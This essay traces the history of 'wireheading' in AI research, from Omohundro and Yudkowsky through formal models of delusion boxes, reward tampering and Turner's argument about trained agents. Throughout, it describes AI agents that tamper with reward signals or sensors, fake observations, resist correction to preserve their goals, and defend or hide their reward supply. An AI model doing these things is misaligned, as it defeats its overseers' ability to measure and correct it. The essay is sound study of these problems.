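Omohundro expected almost any sufficiently advanced AI to develop "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them. One is a drive to preserve its utility function. He explained why in a March 2008 talk about his paper, and later posted the talk as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and energy travelling in circles. A machine that inspects its own code has a reason to remove such inconsistencies, which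 leaves it with a clear utility function. It then has a reason to guard that function, because a future version with a different one would work towards something else.

He then imagined a machine that plays chess and keeps a register of how many games it has won. Suppose it expects to win 10,000 more games if it carries on playing, and could instead write a trillion into the register and never play again:

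| Plan | Further games won | Amount added to the register |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on playing | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Overwrite the register | 0 | About a trillion |

A machine that ranks plans by games won will keep playing, while one that ranks them by the number in the register will overwrite it. Both correctly predict the results of their plans and judge those results by their present goals. In the talk, Omohundro compared overwriting the register to a rat hitting the lever or an alcoholic taking a drink. He thought designers would remove the danger by defining the utility function in terms of what they want to happen in the world.

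The drive to preserve its goals would make the second machine harder to correct. If its designers tried to change its goal to chess, it would predict a smaller number in the register and resist. So this drive is reassuring only if the machine's goals are already right.

Omohundro also listed three exceptions to the drive. A machine might delete part of its utility function to save memory, if it thought that part would never be needed. It might add a desire for revenge and show this to an opponent, to make its threats believable. The third exception is a utility function that refers to itself. If a machine's goal is for the function stored inside it to have the value zero for as long as possible, it should rewrite that function. Omohundro considered this last case obscure and unlikely to be built on purpose.

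### Getting a goal to be about the world

In his video talk *The Wirehead Problem*, Tim Tyler distinguishes two things a machine needs to resist wireheading. It must evaluate changes to its goals by its current goals, and those goals must accurately represent the state it is supposed to produce. Tyler thought the main difficulties come from representing the goal accurately.

Suppose engineers build a superintelligence to cool the planet, give it a set of thermometers and tell it to make the readings as low as possible. It may find that the best plan is to put the thermometers in liquid nitrogen. This does not change its goals, so even an agent that guarded its goals perfectly would do it. The superintelligence may also have no false beliefs. It knows that the planet is as warm as before, but it was told only to lower the readings.

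His other example is a machine that looks for prime numbers and whose utility function refers to a counter of the primes found so far. It can raise the counter without testing any numbers. If only numbers that pass a test were counted, the machine could replace the test with one that every number passes. To rule that out, the designers have to make being prime part of the goal itself. This is feasible for primes, which have an exact definition. Temperature is harder, since the machine needs to understand what it is and how instruments measure it, and what people want from a helpful assistant is even harder to specify.

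A goal that refers to the machine's own model of the world can also be unsafe. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives an example of such a goal, a utility function that leads an agent to delude itself.

Tyler acknowledged that there was little experimental evidence, and no rigorous proof, that real self-modifying machines would keep stable goals. He also noted that the only design known to produce intelligence, a neural network that receives positive and negative feedback, looked especially vulnerable. *AI prediction case study 5* likewise classified Omohundro's forecast as resting on philosophical arguments and expert judgement. The argument could therefore be valid but not apply to the machines people would build.

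### Whether to seal off the score

Lenat's solution had been to put some of the code out of the program's reach. Yudkowsky thought this would probably work for early AIs but not indefinitely, because a machine that improves itself will at some point need to improve its goal system too. He suggested a ban on changes to the goal system, which the AI would follow because its programmers had told it that such changes were probably harmful. The AI would treat any such change as suspect and make none until it could foresee the consequences. As its predictions improved, the ban could become more flexible.

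Omohundro was pessimistic about barriers to self-modification. He said that a machine will treat any barrier as a problem to solve if changing itself serves its goals. Designers might make it feel revulsion at the thought of altering its own code, but it could then build another machine to do the work. Tyler made the same objection, but in his example the machine hires a third party.

These objections apply only to a machine that has a reason to want access to its score. A machine that cares about chess has no such reason, so a barrier is a sensible precaution against accidents like H59. If a machine cares about the register instead, only the barrier keeps it from gaining access, and a machine cleverer than its designers may soon get past it.

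### A machine that makes mistakes

In 2014 Yampolskiy described a consensus among researchers that machines able to predict the effects of modifying themselves would choose not to wirehead. He disagreed, mainly because he doubted that any machine could predict those effects reliably.

One argument Yampolskiy disputed was Yudkowsky's story in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die. Yampolskiy objected that Gandhi somehow knows exactly what the pill does. Someone who finds an unknown pill can only analyse its ingredients and guess, and a machine considering a change to its own code is in a similar position.

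He gave the example of a machine that predicts the consequences of changing its reward function with 99 per cent accuracy, which would be superhuman. It would still get one decision in a hundred wrong, so if it made trillions of decisions a second, it would go astray as soon as someone switched it on.

This exaggerates the risk, because few of those trillions of decisions would be about the reward function, and a cautious machine could reject any change it wasn't sure of. But even if the machine makes only a hundred such changes, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being a mistake, its chance of making no mistakes is about 37 per cent (0.99^100). One remedy is to require a proof, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal, quoted by Yampolskiy, for a "Gödel machine" that rewrites its utility function only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its present one. Such a proof is reliable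 only if the machine describes the world and itself accurately.

Yampolskiy also suggested that a machine that fully understood its own design might conclude that its overall purpose was to fulfil goals of any kind, and could then switch to easier ones. This is less convincing, because a chess machine that ranks its plans by games won would rank the switch the same way and reject it. Yampolskiy doesn't explain how the more general purpose would come to control what the machine does.

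Yampolskiy also discusses competition as a possible safeguard. If many machines competed for limited resources, those that wireheaded would stagnate while the others improved themselves. Addicts are bred out in a similar way in Niven's Known Space stories. Competition would give machines something like the evolutionary history they otherwise lack. Yampolskiy thought this might work for machines at or below human level, but a superintelligence would probably have no rivals, so competition would not eliminate it if it wireheaded.

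### Lobotomies, drugs and the experience machine

Most of these writers also used people as examples, though for different purposes. Yudkowsky used the example of someone refusing a lobotomy to show that an AI could protect its goals without reasoning in a circle. A man who collects hamburgers would be arguing in a circle if he said he cares about them because otherwise he would have fewer hamburgers. But someone who refuses a lobotomy because he values his intelligence is not arguing in a circle, even though his frontal lobes take part in the decision. He is protecting the tissue because of what it lets him do. In the same way, an AI can protect the memory that stores its goals because this helps it achieve them.

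The lobotomy example answers the charge of circularity well, which is all Yudkowsky needed it to do. It would be poor evidence that anyone can resist a wire, because a lobotomy isn't tempting. Gandhi's pill isn't tempting either, because it offers him nothing he wants. A closer human parallel is Yudkowsky's own refusal of Stock's pills, which would simulate the joy of discovery.

*Creating Friendly AI* is largely a warning against inferring what machines will be like from what people are like. Yudkowsky argued that self-interest evolved in humans under particular pressures and would not appear in an AI unless somebody put it there. By the same reasoning, an AI need not love pleasure just because people do, or share any human aversion to the wire. Yudkowsky's case that it would refuse the wire therefore rests on the design of its goals.

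Bill Hibbard, another AI researcher, relied more directly on human behaviour. In a 2011 passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Hibbard says that most people avoid drugs they know will powerfully alter how they evaluate their goals, and that artificial agents can share this trait if their utility functions are based on a model of the outside world. But people avoid drugs for many other reasons, such as cost, illness and the law, and those who take them often know what the drugs do. Hibbard also supported his claim with a mathematical argument.

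Yampolskiy asked why some people wirehead if intelligent agents are supposed to refuse. He counted drug users as wireheads. He argued that people have no explicit reward function and choose their goals arbitrarily, so someone without a real goal has no reason to prefer anything else to wireheading. The more committed people are to a cause, he thought, the less likely they are to give it up for artificial pleasure, and he called someone who would not give up a goal for anything "wirehead proof". He expected drug use to fall when people have a child to care for and to rise when they lose one.

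This fits Karen Scholz, who has given up on life, better than it fits Portenoy's patient, who had a family and neglected them for the current. Inferring from her neglect that her commitment to them was weak would let the theory explain any outcome. Yampolskiy also cites research that more intelligent people are more likely to experiment with drugs. He reads this as support, because intelligent people without a fixed goal explore more. The finding is harder to reconcile with the idea that intelligence itself leads an agent to refuse.

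Brian Tomasik (2014), an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, makes the fullest comparison between people and machines. He adapts Nozick's machine so that it makes you believe that you, your family and the world are perfectly happy. He thinks people refuse to use it because they care about more than their own happiness. He writes this as a sum in which a parent's own happiness counts fully and each child's counts half.

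Suppose a mother's happiness is 6 out of 10, her two children's is 8 each, and she counts each child's happiness half as much as her own. Her total is 6 + 4 + 4 = 14. If she enters the machine, her happiness will rise to 10, but without her the children's will fall to 3 each. Judged by what she knows now, her total would be 10 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 13, so she stays out. Once inside, she would believe the children were at 10 and calculate her total as 20. Tomasik considers this difference crucial. An agent that evaluates an action using the beliefs and values it has before acting will refuse, while one that counts the score it will report afterwards will wirehead.

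The sum also shows how easily the answer can change. If the mother's own happiness outside were 4, her total there would be 12, and she would enter the machine knowing what it would do to the children. She cares about how she feels as well as about the world, and the machine improves how she feels. People have mixed goals like hers. The argument for refusal applies most clearly to an agent that gives no weight to its own reward.

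Tomasik's explanation of why people refuse is also incomplete. Most of Weijers's online respondents refused even when told to ignore the effects on their families. Some may have refused because they cared about real achievements, a motive Tomasik also mentions, and others because they distrusted the machine or were attached to the familiar. An AI would not necessarily have any of these motives.

People may also seem to resist wireheading partly because they are unable to do it. Tomasik observes that a person can't believe something by willing it, because the brain has no wiring that lets conscious decisions rewrite beliefs. Someone running from a predator can't decide to believe that he is relaxing on a beach. Tomasik adds that most animals don't know how to fake their reward signals, and that where drugs are common, evolution will favour animals that don't find them very rewarding. A program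 that can edit its own memory has neither of these protections. He therefore recommends keeping the part of an AI that forms beliefs separate from the part that chooses actions, so that the AI can't choose to believe whatever suits it.

He called his argument speculative, said that experience with real AIs might refute it, and mentioned having heard of AIs that did wirehead themselves. He also expected simple learning programs to do so by accident, like a light-seeking robot that stays pressed against a bulb. Tyler was similarly cautious about the human evidence. He noted that some people refuse drugs while others become addicts, and that most people work for their money while a few rob banks. He thought engineers might do better than evolution at building agents that resist wireheading, but he took the human examples to show only that resistance varies.

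### How the rats replaced Niven

While this argument was developing, Niven's name dropped out of many accounts of the word. Several later writers took "wirehead" straight from the laboratory:

| Source | Origin given for the word |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Stories by Niven and Robinson |
| Omohundro, talk of 2008 | Rats with wires in their pleasure centres |
| Tyler, undated | Rodents with electrodes in their brains |
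| Yampolskiy, 2014 | Olds and Milner's experiments |

The latest example is *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025), which traces the term to experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated themselves, citing Olds and Milner. The paper also cites *Creating Friendly AI* for its discussion of the problem, though its glossary credits Niven.

The idea began with the experiments, but Olds's term was "self-stimulation", and the earliest reported uses of "wirehead" are in fiction. The researchers seem to have confused the origin of the idea with that of the word. The mistake is easy to make because "wirehead" aptly describes a rat with an electrode in its skull.

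Later accounts also made the rats' behavior more extreme. In Omohundro's account, the rats refuse food and sex and press the button all the time. In Yampolskiy's, they give up food, water and sleep until they die early. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes them as forgetting to eat and sleep, and cites the 1954 paper. Rats starved themselves only in later experiments, and only when their daily feeding time was short.

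Crediting Niven rather than the rats raises the question of whether a machine would refuse to wirehead, because his customers choose the electrode and the rats never did. The change of source didn't settle that question, though, since Omohundro credited the rats and still expected a well-designed machine to refuse.

By November 2026 researchers were using "wirehead" as an ordinary technical verb. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports that PPO, a standard method of training by reward, "wireheaded" a signal modelled on satisfying a need. The signal could give only a limited total reward, and solving the task would have earned more, but the trained agents relieved their needs and left the task unsolved. A modest penalty for resetting the signal got them to do the task again.

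## Formal models of agents that seize their reward, 2011 to 2021

Yudkowsky and Omohundro had argued informally that a machine would leave its reward alone if its goals were about the world. In 2011 researchers began to define such machines mathematically and work out what each would do. Most of their agents are variants of AIXI, which Marcus Hutter had devised as a theoretical model of general intelligence. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives the shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but that hardly matters for this purpose, because if AIXI seizes its reward, a lack of intelligence can't be the cause.

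### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* gave agents like AIXI a way to fool themselves. It placed a "delusion box" between the agent and its environment. Each action has two parts, one that affects the environment and one that is a program for the box. The box runs this program on each observation before the agent receives it. The program initially leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that turns them into whatever the agent likes. The box represents any way a real machine might find to alter its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

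They compared four agents that plan in the same way but maximise different things:

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it receives, from 0 to 1 at each step | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal soon, judging by its observations | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a sequence it can predict |
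| Knowledge-seeking | Information about its environment | Doesn't use it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent must first be confident that the box exists. Let p be the probability it assigns to this, and r the average reward it expects per step without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), which assumes that honest behaviour would earn the full reward of 1 if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.6, this threshold is about 71 per cent. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration can make the agent as sure as it needs to be.

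The goal-seeking agent uses the box more readily, because its formula halves the value of success with every step of delay. Suppose reaching the real goal takes ten steps, while using the box to fake a record of success takes three. The real goal is then worth 1/1,024 and the fake one 1/8, so the agent will try to use the box even if it thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that the box exists. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to make its own observations easy to predict.

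Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a lasting reason to leave the box alone, since it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau concluded that such an agent might be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. But this design has a serious drawback, because an agent that values only information has no reason to do what people want from machines, such as cooking dinner or curing diseases, once it can predict the result.

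They offered these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", most of which are less rigorous than proofs. The argument about the reinforcement-learning agent is still hard to fault, because that agent's utility is the reward it receives. According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel.

Ring and Orseau also compared their agents with people who take drugs. The reinforcement-learning agent overwrites only its reward, so it can still reason and observe the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, so they can no longer observe the world accurately. Ring and Orseau thought this was closer to what drugs do to people. The reinforcement-learning agent resembles a user of Niven's droud, while the goal-seeking agent resembles a person floating in the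 tank of Nozick's experience machine.

### A wirehead that guards its socket

Ring and Orseau then made the agents vulnerable by letting the environment read and rewrite their code. They also introduced a "survival agent" whose only goal is to keep its code unchanged. They considered a simple case in which the environment might replace the reinforcement-learning agent with a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and always receives a reward of 0. As long as the reinforcement-learning agent remains itself, the box gives it a reward of 1 at every step. It can lose reward only if its code is changed, so its best plan is the same as the survival agent's.

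Unlike Niven's current addicts, who die of self-neglect in their armchairs, this agent would defend its supply of current. A goal-seeking agent might behave similarly, finding a safe place before it turns on the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that it could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent faces a dilemma, because it has to observe the world to spot danger, but every observation risks a wrong prediction.

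The essay *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* treats machines that hijack their reward as less of a danger. It suggests that a reward maximiser may never become superintelligent, because it has no model of itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. AIXI in its original form has this limitation, since it stands outside the world it acts on, but the agents in the survival argument model an environment that includes their own code. If a wireheaded machine understands that someone could unplug it, it is not harmless.

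### The same plan scored twice

A small calculation shows why two equally well-informed agents can disagree about tampering. It uses a discount factor of 0.9, so each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9.

Suppose a robot sorts parcels and earns a reward of 0.6 a step. It could instead spend one step, unpaid, rewriting its reward function to pay 1 whatever happens, and then never sort another parcel. Honest work is worth

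0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9² + … = 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6.

Tampering pays 0 for one step and 1 ever after, so it is worth

0 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.

A robot that adds up the reward it will receive therefore tampers. A robot that scores both plans by the reward function it has now gets a different answer, because that function pays for sorted parcels and nobody will be sorting any:

| Plan | Counting the reward it will receive | Scoring by its present function |
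|---|---|---|
| Keep sorting parcels | 6 | 6 |
| Rewrite the reward function | 9 | 0 |

Both robots know that tampering leads to a reward of 1 at every step and a heap of unsorted parcels, but only the reward-counting robot chooses to tamper. Greater intelligence wouldn't change its choice, because it has made no error, and would probably help it get access to its own code.

Discounting future reward heavily might stop the robot from tampering. With a discount factor of 0.5, sorting parcels is worth 1.2 and tampering only 1, so the robot keeps sorting. But it does so only because the step without reward lowers the value of tampering too much, and it would tamper as soon as it found a quicker method. An observer watching it sort parcels couldn't tell which way it scores its plans.

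The present function also gives tampering a 0 only because it measures the parcels themselves. If it rewarded parcels that look sorted to a camera, the robot could tape a picture over the lens, and its present function would score this plan very highly. Ring and Orseau make the same point about Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites its utility function only when the change scores well under the present one. The machine would still use the delusion box, because the box changes the inputs to the utility function without changing the function itself.

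### Dewey: the agent works out its own score

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed doing without a reward signal. His observation-utility agent calculates its own score from its history, the record of everything it has done and observed. In plain notation:

value of action a = sum over possible histories h of P(h | a) × U(h)

Here P(h | a) is the probability of history h if the agent takes action a, and U is the utility function. This agent receives no reward, so it gains nothing by seizing a reward channel unless U counts rewards.

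If U depends only on observations, however, the agent is much like Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent and will use the box. The designer has to make U depend on the rest of the history too, and give no credit when the agent's actions show that it faked the result. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues, shows that a suitable U exists whenever some fixed course of action reliably accomplishes the task. U can give credit only while the agent follows that course, although a designer who knew the course could simply program it.

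Dewey also had a proposal for designers who can't write down U. His value learner keeps a pool of possible utility functions and gives each one a probability that depends on the history:

value of action a = sum over h of P(h | a) × [sum over u of P(u | h) × u(h)]

The post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that can deliver your sandwich to your workplace or your home. Suppose the drone thinks you probably want it at home, but the workplace is nearer. If its rule treats any text message that reads "office" as evidence that you want the sandwich at work, the drone can do well by sending itself that message and flying to the workplace. Dewey's designer no longer needs to know what people want, but still needs a rule, P(u | h), for what counts as good evidence of it. If the agent can fake evidence that satisfies the rule, it has a reason to do so.

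### Hibbard: score the model, and keep watching the dogs

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) bases his solution on people, who he says can avoid deluding themselves. He gives the example of his dogs, whose happiness is one of his motives. He could neither see nor hear them as he wrote, so he used his mental model of the house to judge that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. If he watched a film that evening, he would see and hear false events, but he would recognize them as make-believe and his opinion of the dogs would stay the same.

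His agent calculates utility in two steps:

1. From its history h, it finds the model q of the environment that makes P(h | q) × P(q) as large as possible, where simpler models have a higher P(q).
2. It sets u(h) = sum over z of P(z | h, q) × u(h, z), where z is a possible course of events inside the model, including events that the agent can't observe.

Suppose the model gives a 0.9 chance that the dogs are content, which has a utility of 1, and a 0.1 chance that one of them is ill, which has a utility of 0.2. The expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. Playing a recording of happy dogs wouldn't raise this figure, because the model would represent the sound as a recording.

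Hibbard tested the idea on two tiny worlds. In one, the agent can observe a switch that resets at random to on or off every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent scores 1 whenever its last action matches the switch's new position. If it watches the switch, it is always right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875. It can also overwrite its observation of the switch, but then it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it leaves its observations alone.

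The agent refuses the box here because using it would deprive the agent of information. This reason is weaker than any of Nozick's, and it doesn't hold in a perfectly predictable world. There, as Hibbard acknowledges, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe its environment and would lose nothing by switching on the box. He also points out that he has worked through examples and hasn't proved that any broad class of agents avoids delusion.

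The designer still has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. To make an agent care about John Smith's health, the designer supplies a description of him and hopes it will later match something in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard thought designers know enough about the physical world to make this work. A wrong match might be worse than none, since the agent would then use its abilities to look after the wrong thing.

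He also proved that his agents would not rewrite their utility functions. He assumed that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. The proof also applies to agents that maximise reward. The reward-counting parcel robot rewrites its reward function, but it would never give up its aim of maximising reward.

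In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) wrote that, for a reinforcement-learning agent, the delusion box is precisely analogous to the original wireheading experiment, because in both an action raises the reward directly. He then explained why he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict. He predicts from his model of the world that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his relations with his wife, and he cares about both now. He took this as a sign that model-based utility is the natural way to avoid wireheading.

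Hibbard treats his own refusal of the drug as a hint about what to build. This is easier to defend than predicting that machines will refuse too, because the hint can be useful even if many people would accept the drug. But he conflates two dangers in the note. His proof addresses the danger that an agent's values will change, as his would if he took the drug. The box changes only what an agent observes, and for that danger he relies on the dogs, the film and two small worlds.

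### Everitt and Hutter: learn from the reward without believing everything

Reward has a practical advantage over both proposals, because people can give it without having to define what they want. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter tried to keep this advantage in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximise that function. Three formulas show the differences:

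| Agent | Value of action a |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | sum over s, r of B(s \| a) × B(r \| s) × r |
| Fixed utility function | sum over s of B(s \| a) × u(s) |
| Value reinforcement learning | sum over s, r, u of B(s \| a) × B(r \| s) × C(u \| s, r) × u(s) |

B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability that the agent's sensor then shows reward r. C(u | s, r) is the probability that u is the true utility function, given s and r.

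The third formula isn't enough by itself. Everitt and Hutter imagine a chess program that can either keep the game level or lose it. The program assigns a probability of two-thirds to its designers valuing a loss at −1, and one-third to their valuing it at +1. A level game is worth 0 either way. If the program lost on purpose and rigged its sensor to report a reward of 1, it would become certain that its designers value a loss at +1, because only that theory fits a reward of 1 after a loss. It therefore values this plan at 1 and chooses it over the level game. Similarly, a person might accept the wire because he will approve of it afterwards.

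Their remedy is to forbid any action unless two predictions of the reward agree in every state the action might lead to. B(r | s) is the agent's prediction of what the sensor will show in state s, and C(r | s) is its prediction based on its present beliefs about the designers' wishes. With the sensor stuck, the program is certain to see a 1, but its beliefs imply only a one-third chance of a 1, so the rule excludes that plan. Losing with a working sensor is allowed but has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program keeps the game level.

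They proved that, for permitted actions, the long formula simplifies to the sum over s and u of B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s). The reward r no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing by manipulating it. They also built a toy model with twenty states, one for each combination of five situations and four sensor settings. One of those settings made the sensor always read 3, the maximum. The reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. For the constrained agent, under most of the model's parameter settings, only states with an accurate sensor passed the test.

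The proof covers one action followed by one reward, and it assumes that the two sets of predictions agree whenever the sensor is accurate. To ensure this, the designer must know a few states in which the agent is certainly not deceiving itself. Two well-chosen states were enough in the toy model, but nobody knows how many a household robot would need. The rule removes the agent's motive to tamper with its sensor but still permits some tampering. A chess program could keep the game level and jam its sensor at 0 without breaking the rule, since an accurate sensor would read 0 too.

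Everitt and Hutter write in a footnote that a reinforcement-learning agent would enter Nozick's experience machine and a utility agent would not. This follows from how they define the two agents. People would be hard to place in either category, because the answers in Weijers's surveys varied so much with the version of the machine he described.

### How many kinds of wireheading

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues listed wireheading as one of several forms of reward hacking. They traced it to the physical systems needed to compute any reward. Even the score in a board game exists in a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent that can act broadly enough on its surroundings could alter it. If a person gives the reward, the agent may have a reason to coerce or harm that person. They classed a cleaning robot that shuts its eyes to avoid seeing any mess separately,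 under goals that the agent can observe only in part.

One defence they suggest is to judge an agent by the future it is planning. A designer can then penalise the agent for planning to replace its reward function, before the replacement makes a penalty useless. Like Hibbard, they explain the design by comparing it to a human refusal, that of a person who would probably enjoy an addictive drug once he was taking it but doesn't want to become an addict. They also ask for experiments in which something like a delusion box arises naturally in a rich environment, and suggest deliberately leaving weak points as "trip wires" to catch an agent that exploits them.

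The demonstrations that followed were much simpler. *AIXIjs* (2017), a program that runs approximations of AIXI in a small grid, included a tile that replaced every later reward with a number of about 10 quadrillion. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, added variants of this tile to test a list of the things an agent might alter:

| What the agent alters | How a cleaning robot might do it | Simulated |
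|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Overwrite each reward with the maximum | Yes |
| Reward function | Make every state of the room pay the maximum | Yes |
| Observation | Feed itself pictures of a clean floor | Yes |
| Observation function | Change its camera so that every room looks clean | Yes |
| Belief | Edit its memory to record that the room is clean | No |
| Belief update | Treat all evidence as proof that the room is clean | No |

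An agent's incentive to tamper depends on where its reward comes from. The robot gains nothing from false pictures if its reward depends directly on the state of the room, but it can gain from them if its reward depends on what the camera shows. Rewarding the robot for its beliefs, roughly as Hibbard proposed, gives it an incentive to tamper with its memory instead. Majha and colleagues say it is unclear whether an agent that updates its beliefs by the laws of probability would have any reason to tamper with them.

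In their simulations, agents with limited computing power sometimes missed the chance to wirehead, while agents that planned far enough ahead consistently took it. Planning further ahead makes an agent whose goal is reward more likely to wirehead, whereas Yudkowsky had expected a more intelligent machine to see through the trick. The simulations are weak evidence about anything else, because the programmers gave the agents that goal and tested only whether the agents would find the tile.

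In *AIXIjs*, the tile is clearly a cheat, but in other cases people disagree about what counts. Stuart Armstrong's 2019 post *Defining AI wireheading* is about an AI that controls the weather and earns reward for raising air pressure. If it rewrites its reward counter, threatens the people who set the reward, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air, it is clearly wireheading. Filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a disaster, but Armstrong didn't consider it a central case of wireheading, because the pressure really would have gone up. In his examples, an AI wireheads when it takes control of how people measure the goal without meeting the goal itself. He accepted that no definition would be perfectly sharp.

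A reader who commented on *Clarifying wireheading terminology* thought such distinctions mattered less, because an AI that judged its plans by its current values would reject several types of wireheading. Those values must also be about the right thing, as the parcel robot with a picture taped over its lens shows.

### Reward tampering and the rocks and diamonds

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (revised in 2021), Everitt and colleagues replaced much of this vocabulary with the term "reward tampering", which they divided into two problems. In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the rule that turns information into reward. For example, a machine that receives software updates from its manufacturer might write its own update that always gives the maximum reward. In input tampering, the agent falsifies the information instead. For example, a self-driving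 car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have reached its destination, and stop driving.

The division is useful because the two problems need different remedies. A standard agent adds up R(S, θ), where S is the state of the world and θ is the setting of the reward function, using whatever setting will be in force at each future moment. The remedy for reward-function tampering is to use today's setting throughout, which is also what worked for the parcel robot. It lowered the value of tampering from 9 to 0.

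A small game shows that this isn't the end of the matter. An agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its users want diamonds, but by mistake its reward function starts out paying for rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the payment for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1. Everitt and colleagues work out what three agents would do:

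- The standard agent sets both payments to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds alike.
- An agent that uses today's function, and foresees that a new function would change its later behaviour, keeps away from the tiles and from the user. It gathers rocks.
- An agent that uses today's function, and plans as though it will always have that function, has no reason to avoid the user or to touch the tiles. It gets corrected and gathers diamonds.

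The rock-gatherer protects its goal from both temptation and correction, as Omohundro predicted. The diamond-gatherer accepts correction only because it plans without accounting for the fact that its function could change.

Even these results hold only under certain conditions, such as that nobody else reacts to the agent's reward function. If other people could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. The diagrams that Everitt and colleagues use can rule out an incentive to tamper but cannot show that one exists.

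To prevent input tampering, they recommend a version of Hibbard's idea in which the reward depends on the agent's beliefs and the agent judges its plans with its current model of the world. The agent therefore has no reason to corrupt its later beliefs. This partly answers the question that Majha and colleagues left open. The approach works only if the reward function can interpret the beliefs correctly, which may be difficult when they consist of thousands of numbers inside a neural network. If it misinterprets them, the agent may find beliefs that the function scores too highly.

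The new terms left some ambiguity. Everitt and colleagues first say that reward tampering excludes "gaming" a badly designed reward function, but later describe input tampering as a variety of gaming. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally defined the wider term, reward hacking, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a substitute for the true reward "unhackable" if an agent can never do better by the substitute while doing worse by the true reward. They prove that, over all possible ways of behaving, a substitute that really differs from the true reward is unhackable only if one of the two is constant. Almost any imperfect score can therefore be hacked, even if the agent can't reach the machinery that computes it.

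Africa and Ting still use the older word "wireheading" for reward hacking that interferes with measurement. They add that a better-written reward fixes ordinary reward hacking, but preventing wireheading requires a system in which the agent has no control over its reward signal.

In all of these models, the researcher specifies the agent's objective in advance. Everitt and colleagues count any agent that optimises a reward signal as a reinforcement-learning agent, which makes it nearly true by definition that such an agent has a reason to tamper. They set aside the possibility that a trained system develops an objective of its own. A company that trains a parcel robot by rewarding it for sorting might end up with the robot that values tampering at 9, the one that values it at 0, or one that doesn't score its plans at all. The company can't use the formulas to determine which it has.

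## Do people's refusals tell us what trained agents will do? The dispute since 2021

Since 2021, AI researchers have disagreed about whether training a system with reward would produce an agent that wants the reward itself. Several of them use people as evidence, because people are the clearest example of capable learners partly shaped by reward, and most people say they would refuse the wire.

### What reward strengthens

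Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not "the optimization target", meaning that a system trained by reward will not usually come to value reward above everything else. He was writing about deep reinforcement learning, in which each reward adjusts a neural network to make it more likely to repeat what it just did. *Two notions of a goal* and several other essays have since taken up his thesis.

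In one of Turner's examples, a person goes out for pizza with friends after work. The first bite releases reward in the brain, and a process called credit assignment strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. These might include the thought that the pizza shop is nearby, the hope of a fun evening, and the movement of lifting the slice. None of them is about reward, so the person becomes more inclined to go out for pizza. If the person had instead been thinking that pizza activates their reward circuitry, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought, and enough such evenings might have produced a wirehead. Turner saw no reason to expect thoughts of that kind to come first.

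Turner applied this to a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The presses strengthen whatever makes the robot notice trash and pick it up. Later the robot learns how the button works and could press it itself. It predicts that pressing the button would make it keener on pressing buttons, and that the trash would then stay on the floor, so it leaves the button alone. Yudkowsky's machine refused for the same reason, but he relied on designers to give it goals about the world. Turner thought that training on reward would usually produce such goals without designers having to specify them.

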